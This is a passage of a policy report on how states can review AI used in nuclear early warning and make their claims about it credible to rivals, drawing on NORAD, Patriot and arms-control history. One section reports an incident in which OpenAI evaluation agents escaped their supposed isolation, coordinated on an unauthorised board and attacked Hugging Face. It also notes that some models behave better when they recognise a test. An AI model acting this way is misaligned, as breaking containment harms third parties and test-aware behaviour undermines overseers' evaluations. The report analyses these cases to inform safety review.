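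The two inquiries judged the danger differently. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people had caught the error. GAO wrote that the false warnings nearly caused an international crisis. Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, objects that the outcome might have been worse if the alerts had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. That scenario is realistic, since a Soviet training launch in March 1980 had itself led American officers to convene a threat assessment conference.

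The direct causes of the false alarms were testing on the live system and the lack of checks on outgoing messages. Neither inquiry traced the alarms to the divided management or the rules for buying computers. NORAD later got its separate test facility for $16 million. After the public failure, approval took less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, counted eight successes and one probable success. But Patriot units also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

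Before the war, users believed that the software would not confuse aircraft with missiles. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley 2007), an Army Research Laboratory study, links this trust to Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Yet operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Later versions did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training and procedures did not include information about it. In Iraq, the software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

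A second safeguard also had a known weakness. Friendly aircraft identify themselves to air defences with an electronic signal, and this system had performed poorly in many exercises. The board wrote that it "remains puzzled" about why a lasting repair never attracted enough support.

The conditions of use had also changed. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, so Patriot worked largely automatically and the Army taught crews to trust it. But in Iraq, coalition flights far outnumbered missiles, by about 41,000 to nine. If each of roughly 60 Patriot units had observed every flight once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations, and even an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three mistakes. An assessor who considered only Patriot's performance against missiles would have rated it nearly perfect.

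In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft. Hawley adds that the crews' job had gradually changed from operating the system to supervising it, but that the Army never examined their ability to do the new job as rigorously as it did the equipment.

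Evidence of the error existed before the war, but no one acted on it until after the deaths. Patriot was used in combat, where the Army could discover its mistake. Nuclear warning software may run for decades without the event it is designed to detect ever occurring, so a mistaken approval can go uncorrected for much longer.

### Mistaken assurance at an AI developer

The AI company OpenAI had a similar failure in July 2026. It was running a cyber evaluation with agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, and believed it had isolated them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company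 that hosts AI models.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it to its own test until 20 July, when it found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) cautions that the incident does not show that a language model could get into a nuclear command system. A military network with no outside connection would be a harder target than a company's test environment. But a capable developer had wrongly believed that its agents were isolated, which is a claim about architecture, like the claim that no AI component can send a launch order. An assessor should have someone try to break the isolation rather than accept a diagram as proof of it.

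Some models behave better when they recognise a test, so assessors may also approve a model that behaves worse in service. To assess a language model that drafts options for commanders, they would need both tests that look like ordinary work and records of how the model behaves after it enters service.

### Reviewers inside the government and outside it

Independent reviewers neither built the system nor gain from its approval. They can work for the government, provided the programme under review does not control their careers or budget.

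In 1983, the US Congress created a weapons test authority separate from the military services that buy the weapons. Its head, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), answers to the defense secretary and Congress. Two years after the Patriot shootdowns, DOT&E said evaluators had to present the system with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. The office also publishes unclassified findings on named weapons and keeps sensitive details in classified reports. In 2013, for example, it published the dates of the Army's user test of new Patriot software.

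American law generally bars a major weapon from full-rate production until the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation has reported on it, but production can go ahead even if the report is unfavourable. A retrained AI model has no production run, so a state would have to apply a similar rule to software updates. The department whose weapons the director's office evaluates can also cut the office's staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reduced it to fewer than 50 people, about half the previous number.

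Nuclear weapons have their own surety programme, which covers their safety, security and control. Interagency safety groups study each weapon system before it enters service and periodically afterwards. They look for positive measures against accidental explosion, unauthorised or unintended launch, and theft. Like the always/never rule, these standards do not cover the quality of the warning. A state that cites nuclear certification as evidence for its warning software should therefore say whether the certifiers examined that software. The programme also depends on people following its rules. The National Security Archive recalls that in 2007 the Air Force accidentally moved nuclear-armed cruise missiles from one base to another.

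Legislative auditors are harder for a defence ministry to silence, but they mostly have to rely on persuasion. GAO had recommended centralised management, more suitable computers and reliable backup power for NORAD. By 1981, GAO reported, NORAD had taken over its own contracts and was planning replacement computers. Four years later, GAO (1985) testified that the system still used incompatible computers and that the central command post still lacked its uninterruptible power supply.

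Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, proposes that military officials in nuclear-armed states report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and undergo independent audits. He does not say who would conduct the audits. A body like GAO could do so in a country whose legislature can demand secret files. China and North Korea would need some other arrangement.

Panels of cleared outsiders can bring in people who had no part in the original decision. The Defense Science Board's Patriot panel took about ten months, heard from the Army, Air Force, manufacturers and other analysts, and recommended giving operators more control. Some members, however, worked for contractors such as General Dynamics and SAIC, and the panel's government adviser came from the Army office responsible for missile defence programmes. The panel's criticism was still blunt, and Hawley's team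 inside the Army reached much the same conclusions about the crews' role.

Shanahan wants experts from technology companies and universities to support the government's studies of AI in and around nuclear command. This would help with the shortage of people who understand both fields. But a company's experts should not review their own employer's model, and there may be few others who know it as well as they do.

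Shanahan also calls for rigorous red-teaming. Who decides what the red team may attack is crucial. In early 1980, a team ordered to test NORAD's sensors and main computer could have done so thoroughly without ever examining the equipment that sent out the results. A team testing an AI warning tool should be free to attack the data feeds, message formats and crew procedures, and should report to someone outside the programme.

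### Fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, reviewers check whether the whole chain of safeguards against unauthorised, accidental or mistaken nuclear use still works together, including those that different organisations own. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up a five-member committee for this purpose in 1990 under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations.

Congress ordered a new independent review in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022 and told the Pentagon to conduct it in a similar way. The review covers nuclear weapons, the command and communications system, and the attack warning and assessment system. Congress asked for technical, procedural and policy measures to make digital technology more secure and reliable and to prevent inadvertent use, whether from an accident, a misinterpretation or a deliberate act. The mandate is public, but little has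 been published about the findings. A foreign official can therefore tell that the review's scope was broad enough, but not whether the reviewers examined any AI component or what the Pentagon changed afterwards.

The NTI has urged other nuclear-armed states to carry out their own reviews. In July 2026 a meeting of Nobel laureates, scientists, policymakers and religious leaders in Rome called for fail-safe reviews to protect nuclear forces from "unauthorized control or manipulation by AI". The European Leadership Network proposes that each review check whether anyone could corrupt the data or outputs, whether responsibility is clear, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. It wants states to repeat the reviews as the technology changes. Each government could start alone, without signing a treaty or showing a rival its systems.

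Other nuclear-weapon states have bodies that could contribute. Britain's Ministry of Defence has a nuclear safety regulator inside its Defence Safety Authority. France has a safety authority for military nuclear activities and an inspector of nuclear weapons, who checks the forces on the government's behalf. Russia's Defence Ministry supervises the nuclear safety of its own forces. China has said very little about who reviews its systems. The public roles of the British, French and Russian bodies centre on warheads, reactors and custody, so it is unclear whether any of them could reject warning software. Britain also relies on warning data from the United States, so a purely British review could miss faults in the American software that processes it.

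### What to settle before a review begins

Reviewers' findings depend on their access, so they need records of failed tests as well as successful ones, the log of false alarms in service, and permission to test the connected system with its crew. The state has to start keeping that log long before the reviewers arrive, as NORAD's missing records show. If a private company supplies the model, the purchase contract should guarantee access to the weights and training data, since the company may refuse later.

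Reviewers' independence depends on who appoints them, who pays them and where they expect to work next. Complete independence is unrealistic in a field this small and secret. The Defense Science Board published its members' affiliations, which at least lets readers judge conflicts of interest. A state can also add safety engineers or statisticians from aviation or nuclear power, who know how systems fail and have no future contracts to protect.

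If reviewers can only advise, a system may enter service despite their objections, as happened to GAO in 1979. Letting them decide, as the rewritten early-warning pledge lets its safety authority do, would usually prevent this but would cause delay. A veto could also make reviewers too cautious, because they will be blamed for a failure but probably not for keeping an outdated system running. Comparing the new system with the existing software, as in that pledge, would reduce this problem, and so would allowing reviewers to approve a limited use.

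The state should also decide in advance what it will publish, because officials will be tempted to say less once they know the result. After the June 1980 alerts, Brown promised Carter that the Pentagon would be "brutally honest internally" but make its repairs with "a minimum of publicity". He was worried about how the Soviet Union would see American command and control, but the press had the story within days.

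The board's Patriot summary is a better model. It identified the main failures and proposed remedies in a few pages, while the full report remained classified. A similar summary for AI could state what the reviewers examined, which standard they applied, whether the system met it and whether anyone overruled them, though a rival may still doubt these statements. It should also say what the reviewers could not explain. In June 1980, for example, the Pentagon told reporters that a 46-cent chip had caused the false alerts, but in July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again in tests.

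## Making a public claim believable

A rival learns nothing from a published review summary if a government with failing software would have published the same words. The same is true of a leader's speech, a law or a cancelled programme. Political scientists have studied which actions help a rival judge whether a government's claim is true.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker gives up nothing by making, whether it is true or false. It can still be informative if the speaker has no reason to lie, as when a pilot tells a control tower the aircraft's altitude. Nuclear rivals are partly in this position, because each is safer if the other's early warning works. But a state with bad warning software would still like its rival to think the software is good, since a worried rival may disperse its missiles early in a crisis. A state therefore has the same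 reason to call its software reliable whether the software is good or bad.

In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling proposed that states could make their commitments credible by tying their own hands (Reiter 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*). *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways to make a claim costly. Leaders tie their hands when they make a public commitment and will be punished for breaking it, for example by voters. These penalties are called audience costs. Leaders sink costs when they do something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. For AI in nuclear command, a government would tie its hands by publicly promising to report every waiver of a safety standard, and would sink costs by building a separate test centre.

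Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that a credible signal has to be costly to a dishonest sender, though not necessarily to an honest one. A billion-dollar test centre is therefore weak evidence that a state's software works if a state with failing software would also pay for one to calm its rivals.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines an extreme case of this problem: how the United States could reassure other countries if AI were about to give it overwhelming power. An aggressive government would gain even more than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm, so it would bear any sunk cost that a restrained government would. Audience costs might also fail, because voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary.

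Both objections are weaker for a reliability claim. A government that lies about its warning software mostly saves the time and money that proper testing would take, so a moderate penalty might outweigh the gain. Its voters also have a selfish reason to care, since a false alarm could start a war that kills them. But a penalty deters only if somebody might discover the lie, and a government could break its promise without being penalised in a classified programme that outsiders cannot inspect.

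Fearon's two signals, sunk costs and tied hands, differ in when the cost falls and whether it depends on what the state does later. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds the other two combinations of these properties. Instalment costs fall in the future whatever the state does. Reducible costs fall at the start, but the state can recover some of them by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs raised credibility even when they were low, while the other three raised it only when they were high.

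*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applies all four ideas to AI. It treats public commitments to test AI models as tying hands, testbeds as sunk costs, continuing verification as an instalment cost, and investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost.

The last example suits early warning well. A model that engineers can inspect may cost more to build, but the state recovers some of that cost each time it traces a fault or retests the model after retraining. A state that never meant to test the model would recover nothing. Other items on the list are less convincing. CSET counts votes in multilateral bodies as tying hands, yet a state with poor software can vote as easily as one with good software.

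### How far a rival's belief should move

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this comparison exact. All the figures that follow are illustrative. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a state's warning software meets the stated standard. Of the states that meet such a standard, 95 per cent make a public pledge of reliability. So do 90 per cent of those that do not. If the state makes the pledge, the chance that it meets the standard is

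(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.51, or about 51 per cent.

Now suppose the state accepts a joint demonstration, in which experts from both sides watch the software at work. States that meet the standard accept 60 per cent of the time, and the others 15 per cent. The chance becomes

(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.80, or 80 per cent.

An observer's confidence after the act depends on their starting confidence and on the ratio between the two rates, which is 4 for the demonstration and barely above 1 for the pledge. A rival who began with 10 per cent confidence would reach only about 31 per cent after the same demonstration, so an act that satisfies a neutral observer can leave an enemy unconvinced.

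A refusal is also evidence. In this example, 5 per cent of the states that meet the standard decline to pledge, compared with 10 per cent of those that do not, so a state's silence should lower its rival's confidence that it meets the standard from 50 to 33 per cent. Refusing the demonstration lowers it to 32 per cent. When nearly every state makes a pledge, making it therefore gives little reassurance, but declining to make it reduces confidence considerably. The rival still has to consider innocent reasons for refusing. Russia objects to undefined terms, and a state with excellent software may turn down a demonstration to protect its secrets.

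Nobody has the data to calculate these percentages, so an analyst has to estimate them, and the answer is sensitive to the estimate. If 30 per cent of states with bad systems would accept the demonstration, belief rises to 67 per cent instead of 80. The most useful number to debate is how often a state with a bad system would accept, and officials tend to overlook it when they ask only whether a rival's gesture "looks sincere".

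### Liars and honest mistakes

Costly signals screen out deceit but not honest error. A state decides whether to accept a demonstration based on what it believes about its software, and that belief may be wrong. When NORAD's commander wrote in March 1980 that "stringent safeguards" would prevent another false warning, he probably believed it, so the threat of a penalty for lying would not have stopped him.

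Suppose that, in the example, a quarter of the states that fail the standard wrongly think they meet it. They accept the demonstration 60 per cent of the time, as often as states that do meet it, while states that know their software is bad never accept. A quarter of 60 per cent is 15 per cent, so honest mistakes could account for every failing state that accepts. Making the signal more burdensome for liars would then achieve nothing, because they already refuse, and the rival's confidence would stay at 80 per cent.

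If half of the failing states did not know they were failing, 30 per cent of failing states would accept the demonstration and confidence would reach only 67 per cent, again without any state lying. Better testing and independent review reduce this kind of error because they change what the state knows before it makes a claim. The demonstration may also help if the software fails in front of the visitors, but these figures count only the decision to accept it.

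A rival should judge separately whether a government is telling the truth about its system and whether it could know the truth. An admiral's threat to resign or a president's personal guarantee can help a rival judge the government's honesty, but only evidence about the testing and the reviewers can help it judge whether the government could know.

### Seven public acts

A leader's statement alone gives rivals little reason to believe a commitment. It binds the leader only as far as they value a reputation for keeping promises, and it may not outlast them. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem, in which a state's decision-makers are replaced and those who stay change their aims. Patell and Guest still see some value in statements that officials repeat consistently over years, because a rival can compare them and notice when the wording changes.

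Published doctrine is somewhat harder to fake. Officers train on it and planners write procedures to fit it, so a government that privately intends something else has to keep two sets of instructions or confuse its own forces. But like the existing pledges, a doctrine can accurately state who makes a decision without addressing the quality of the data.

A statute makes changing course a public procedure, because a government that wants to drop the requirement has to ask the legislature to repeal it. Until then, auditors can cite it. Laws also help with a weakness that Quek identifies in instalment costs: a state may stop incurring them. A ministry that has promised yearly retests can quietly let them lapse, but a legal duty to report each retest makes the lapse visible. This works best where the legislature is independent. Autocracies do face audience costs, according to earlier research,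 but only to some extent. The law also needs to include a test that a bad system would fail. The American statement of policy of December 2024 contains no test, so a government with poor software could easily comply with it.

A government's claim that its software meets a standard is more believable if it publishes the standard before testing begins. If it publishes afterwards, it can choose a threshold that its software has already passed. A government that announces the threshold and a date for the result in advance risks having to report a failure or explain why it has not published a result. A state that expects its software to fail would be much less willing to take that risk.

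A government needs its reviewers' help to release a misleading review summary. Officials can pressure colleagues, but a named statistician from civil aviation would risk a professional reputation by helping. A summary is also more believable if it includes bad news, for example that the software did badly in heavy cloud and that crews must switch to the older system in those conditions.

Disclosing a failure is unusual because it gives a rival evidence about both whether a state is lying and whether it is mistaken. The rival becomes less confident in the faulty component but has reason to think better of the state's testers, since a state that tests badly finds few faults to disclose. An admission loses most of this value if the press has already reported the failure, as it did within days of the false alerts in June 1980. Disclosure can also expose a weakness, and Yoder argues that even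 states with good intentions are reluctant to send reassuring signals because the most prominent ones make them more vulnerable. A government can reduce this danger by disclosing a fault only after repairing it or withdrawing the tool.

A state that cancels a programme gives up what it would have provided. In August 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun, after operational tests and about $1.8 billion of spending. A rival could see that American testers were able to stop a weapon even after the Army had spent that much on it. Yoder's work suggests a difficulty here too, because an observer may not know which concern motivated an act. A state might cut a warning tool from its budget because the tool failed its tests, money ran short, or a secret replacement was ready. The state could make its reason clearer by publishing the standard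 first and then naming the part the tool failed.

Companies can weaken any of these signals by contradicting the government. CSET notes that matching statements from government and industry can strengthen a commitment. But if a minister says a tool only ranks satellite detections while its maker advertises it as an "automated response" product at a trade fair, a foreign analyst will want to know which description is true.

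### The locks on American warheads

Permissive action links are locks that stop a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the correct code. They show how a state can publicise a safety measure without revealing the secret that makes it work. The idea gained support through an inspection in late 1960. Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy visited NATO installations in Europe and then recommended electronic devices to improve custody and control of the weapons there, according to a transcript of a later committee session.

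The main worries at the time were about America's own side. The National Security Archive summarises the locks' purpose as preventing "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted the dispersal of weapons to European allies until plans for the locks were under way. On 6 June 1962 Kennedy signed *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), a White House order to buy the locks for every weapon in NATO commands, whether for American or allied forces. The administration had to ask Congress for a supplementary appropriation to buy them.

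Later accounts add that American officials described the locks publicly that year partly so that Moscow would adopt them. They cite a December speech by John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel. That motive is plausible but less certain than the concern about allies and unstable officers, which is enough to explain Kennedy's decision.

The locks were a useful signal because they burden a government that wants central control far less than one that secretly wants its field commanders to be able to fire on their own. An official could also explain the principle without revealing a code. But a Soviet analyst who read about the locks could not tell whether the Americans had installed them or were using them properly. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later claimed that a similar lock on Minuteman missiles had been set to eight zeros for years. The Air Force denied it. If Blair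 was right, the architecture claim "our missiles have coded locks" would have been true but almost useless as evidence of central control.

Moscow could still benefit without believing the American claim. A safety method works for anyone who copies it, and the Soviet Union later fitted its own blocking devices, though this does not show that American publicity gave it the idea. With AI, a state could likewise publish a good way to test tired crews with planted errors, and a rival that distrusted the state's results could use the method on its own officers.

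### When a state wants to look dangerous

States want more from their rivals than reassurance. In what Yoder calls coercive bargaining, a state tries to convince its opponent that it is willing to fight, so it has a reason to exaggerate the danger. It might then want others to believe that its nuclear forces are more automatic than they are.

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether a nuclear threat is more effective when people believe AI will carry it out automatically. Participants in Britain read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, he keeps control of the weapons. In the other, Russian AI will launch automatically when early-warning systems detect the NATO attack. Participants then rated how likely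 Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and said whether Britain should join the attack.

They ran the experiment three times:

| Participants | Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | Willingness to cross the line |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 12 percentage points higher with automation | Lower: 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9 per cent without automation |
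| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No statistically significant difference |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | About 39 per cent in both versions | About 9 points lower with automation |

In the first version, the public read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Later versions omitted that sentence, which made the contrast between the two threats less stark. Each member of the public saw one of the two threats, while each member of parliament (MP) saw both, in random order, because the sample of MPs was so small.

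The MPs thought Russia equally likely to carry out either threat, yet they were more willing to give in to the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment's results fit either explanation. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a popular article by Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), summarises the study as showing that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Only the first group showed both effects, since the MPs did not find the automated threat more credible.

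The study is also limited because answering a questionnaire is very different from making decisions during a war, and all three samples considered the same country and crisis. The MPs are closer to real decision-makers, but few specialize in nuclear strategy. The most important limit for a state tempted to bluff is that the study did not test whether people would believe an unconfirmed claim. Every participant in the automated condition read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that even an uncertain claim could work if the target thinks it might be true.

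If they are right, a state has a reason to pretend its system is automated, or at least to leave the question open. If a rival's statement on human control is oddly vague, the vagueness may be deliberate. This incentive may also conflict with claiming that the system is reliable. The first public group rated an accidental Russian launch about 13 points more likely when the system was automated, and fear of an accident could itself persuade a target to back down. A government using that fear would weaken it by publishing reassuring test results. The MPs showed no significant difference on accidents, so the effect on decision-makers may be small.

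### Do human-control pledges cost anything?

Critics often say that states gave up nothing in the pledges they have already made. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that Biden and Xi found it easy to agree on human control because neither would have considered the alternative. Political leaders trust their own judgement, and a democratic leader who proposed handing launch decisions to a machine could expect to lose office. In China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission may order a launch. The commentary also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

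If that is right, states would sign the pledge whatever their private plans, and a rival should learn almost nothing from a signature. The argument is persuasive about leaders in normal times, but it is too sweeping. Soviet leaders used the Perimeter system to arrange in advance to hand over the launch decision. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, the system would pass launch authority to a lower-level official in a bunker if it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and could not reach the leaders. The leaders feared dying before they could retaliate, and overconfidence in their own judgement would not have removed that fear.

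The British experiment is another reason to think the pledge burdens some of the states that make it. A state that has promised human control cannot hint at an automatic launch system without suggesting that it has broken its word. This burdens only governments that might make such a threat, which are the ones the pledge should restrain. The burden is probably small, since a leader willing to threaten nuclear war may not care much about an old communiqué. China's delay in making a similar pledge may be further evidence of a burden. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French pledge. China did not affirm its narrower version until November, and Russia has not followed. That could reflect a general reluctance to discuss nuclear weapons with Washington, so it does not prove that the pledge itself was a burden.

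Defenders of the pledges mostly make a different argument, that the pledges set a norm. A host on Lawfare's podcast observed that this is the one AI topic where something resembling international regulation exists. A norm can matter even if it is no evidence of present intentions, because intentions change. A later leader who wanted an automatic system would have to abandon a stated policy, and officers, legislators and allies could cite that policy in objecting. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* calls the commitments "meaningful first steps". It also notes that the major nuclear-armed states have no agreed definitions and are not discussing how to enforce the principle, which makes it easier for a later leader to claim that an automatic system complies.

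The norm is worth having and takes little effort to maintain, but a rival should give it no weight when judging whether warning software works. A state that wants credit for reliability could include in its next restatement of the norm a date by which it will publish the standard its warning software has to meet. Other governments could then check whether it met the date.

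## Exchanging assurances with rivals before deployment

In a private exchange, a rival's officials can ask what a state's public claims mean, and the state can tell them things it would not publish. Diplomats use the term confidence-building measures for notifications, technical exchanges and similar steps that reduce doubt between states without limiting their forces. The term entered diplomacy with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, as Puscas recounts in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute. Under the Act, 35 states agreed to give one another voluntary notice of major military activities. Agreements in 1986 and 1990 added verification, on-site inspections and yearly exchanges of military information. Exchanges about AI in nuclear command have barely reached the stage of voluntary notice agreed at Helsinki.

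*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a report sponsored by the US State Department, contains the fullest list of options. The ideas came from a tabletop exercise and from discussions with engineers and officials, and they fall into four groups: limits on use, standards for safety and testing, crisis communication, and shared education. Each group is ordered from options that need little effort and collaboration to those that need a great deal. The testing options, for example, start with an American official promising internal standards for nuclear weapon systems and end with a multilateral agreement backed by inspections.

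These scales rank steps by difficulty, but an official with secrets to protect needs them ranked by how much they reveal. An ambassador's WhatsApp message about an incident with an AI weapon is at the easy end of the communication scale, yet it could reveal more than a glossary that takes years to negotiate.

### What each exchange gives away

Governments reveal the least when they exchange only their definitions of terms such as "artificial intelligence", "early warning" or "human control". Puscas gives a precedent from cyber security, where the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) agreed in 2013 to share lists of their national terms and leave a common glossary for later. Even a list of differences helps, because "we have no AI in early warning" means one thing to a government that counts only trained models as AI and another to a government that counts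 any automatic sorting. Exchanging definitions clarifies what a pledge covers, but not whether anyone keeps it. A government can also abuse the exchange by choosing a definition that excludes its own software, or by refusing to discuss anything else until all the terms are settled.

Exchanges on doctrine also cover the roles of humans and AI. In July 2026, the European Leadership Network responded to the Rome Declaration by proposing voluntary exchanges on national principles for human control. More than 200 people attended the Rome meeting that adopted the declaration on 16 July. The declaration calls for fail-safe reviews, human control, longer decision times and better crisis communications. The network says that, at a minimum, leaders should know when AI has generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard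 it.

A rival's delegation could ask about each part of that minimum. The answers would help most to ease the fear that the other side has handed the launch decision to a machine. But the delegation answering can just read out its published doctrine, or exaggerate its automation to look dangerous. Questions can also serve espionage, since an official who asks how long an officer has to overrule the software may want to know how to overload the officer.

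Notice of a planned integration tells the rival what will change and when. It removes the surprise of discovering a new system through intelligence and having to guess its purpose. A state could send the notice while the tool is still in its hidden trial, with its output kept from duty officers:

> We are testing a machine-learning tool that ranks satellite detections for officers in our early-warning centre. The officers will begin using it no earlier than 1 March, and only if our nuclear safety authority certifies it. It will have no connection to any system that can authorise or transmit a launch order, and the existing software will keep running alongside it. We will confirm the date two weeks ahead and tell you if we withdraw the tool.

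An enemy that knows the date may probe the sender's system in the first weeks of March, when crews are still learning to use it. The recipient could also be misled if the sender announces its harmless tools and hides the others.

Notifications of missile launches offer a working model for these assurances. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have had an agreement to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, including the launch and impact areas. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, Russia also has a notification agreement with China. The United States and China have no such agreement, although Beijing voluntarily notified Washington before its Pacific missile tests in 2024 and 2026. These notices also help with testing AI, because they give the recipient's testers a recording of a launch whose nature they know.

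A notice also has to reach the right people. Norway told the Russian foreign ministry in advance about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but the message never got to the radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and the alarm went as far as President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

States that exchange test principles describe how they test but do not share results or scenarios. A state might say that it sets the threshold before testing, uses recordings the developers have not seen, includes tired crews, and retests a system after retraining it. Technical participants in the work by Wehsener and colleagues thought governments could exchange such principles without revealing sensitive methods. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) adds that much military AI has commercial origins, so some relevant standards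 and testing practices are already public and an agreement can refer to them.

Exchanging assurances is meant to ease the fear that a rival is skipping tests. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the American think tank CNAS, describes how this fear can become self-fulfilling, with each side rushing out poorly tested systems because it expects the other to do so first. Learning that the other side tests seriously could slow both down, provided that it is true. However, a government can claim to use methods it does not, and even an honest list of test conditions can be dangerous if it is detailed, because an enemy who sees that it omits heavy cloud could learn when to attack. States should therefore share their testing principles but not their test scenarios.

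In an incident report, a state admits to a rival that an odd movement of forces or an intrusion into the rival's network was a malfunction and not the start of an attack. Leaders may have only a few minutes to decide how to respond to a missile warning, so the state has to send its first message before anyone knows the cause. That message can include what happened, what the state's forces are doing and when an explanation will follow. Wehsener and colleagues suggest that national computer emergency teams, which already have contacts across borders, also handle AI incidents.

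A state could abuse incident reporting by blaming software for a deliberate act. If caught probing a rival's command network, it could say that an AI agent had escaped its controls, an excuse that has sounded plausible since July 2026. To guard against this, the rival can insist on the promised explanation and compare the state's reports with its own intelligence. It can then trust the state somewhat more if the reports include incidents it had missed, and less if they omit incidents it knows about.

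Officials from both sides could play through a crisis between fictional countries in which a fictional warning tool fails. Each side could then see whether the other's officials questioned the machine, though those officials might be feigning caution while studying which arguments sway their opponents. In a tabletop exercise run by Wehsener and colleagues, players trusted human sources of advice more than machine sources. This is the reverse of the automation bias seen in laboratory studies, perhaps because a tabletop exercise leaves more time for doubt than a night shift does. The European Leadership Network also proposes a step that reveals less, which is to give advance notice of real exercises involving autonomous systems so that nobody mistakes a drill for preparation for an attack.

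Liaison officers see the most because they sit in or near the other side's warning centre while it operates. They can ask about an alarm as it happens and call their own government. They will also notice staffing, routines and sensor coverage, so intelligence services would want to choose them. The host can filter what it shows them.

### Promises of 1971 and 1994

In September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to reduce the risk of nuclear war. The first article committed each country to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its own arrangements against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Neither had to describe those arrangements, meet a standard or admit an inspector, so the promise was easy to sign and little either country could do would break it.

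Other articles are more useful because they specify which events require notification. Each side must notify the other immediately if an unexplained incident might involve a nuclear detonation. It must do the same when its warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, if this could create a risk of nuclear war. France and Britain made similar agreements with Moscow in 1976 and 1977, and India and Pakistan signed one on nuclear accidents in 2007.

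The 1971 agreement's weak point is that each government decides whether an event is risky enough to report. After the false alarm of 9 November 1979, the American assurance that its forces were under reliable control took 25 days to reach the Soviet embassy. Washington could have argued that it had no duty to notify Moscow, because no sensor had detected an object and the fault lay in the computers. A government could make the same argument about a false label from an AI classifier. Washington and Moscow could prevent this with a short protocol that adds unexplained output from warning software to the agreement's list of events. They could also replace the words "as it deems necessary" with a duty to tell the other side when a new kind of software enters the warning system. China is not a party to the agreement, so it would need a separate text.

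Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced in January 1994 that by the end of May their countries would stop aiming strategic missiles at each other. If both sides kept it, the pledge reduced the danger of an accidental launch, since an American land-based missile launched by accident would have headed for the open ocean. But the targets were computer settings that the other side could not see, and by most accounts crews could restore the old ones within seconds or minutes. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that a Russian missile fired without authority would revert to its wartime target anyway. The pledge was popular because it required so little, and other pairs of states copied it, including the United States and China in 1998.

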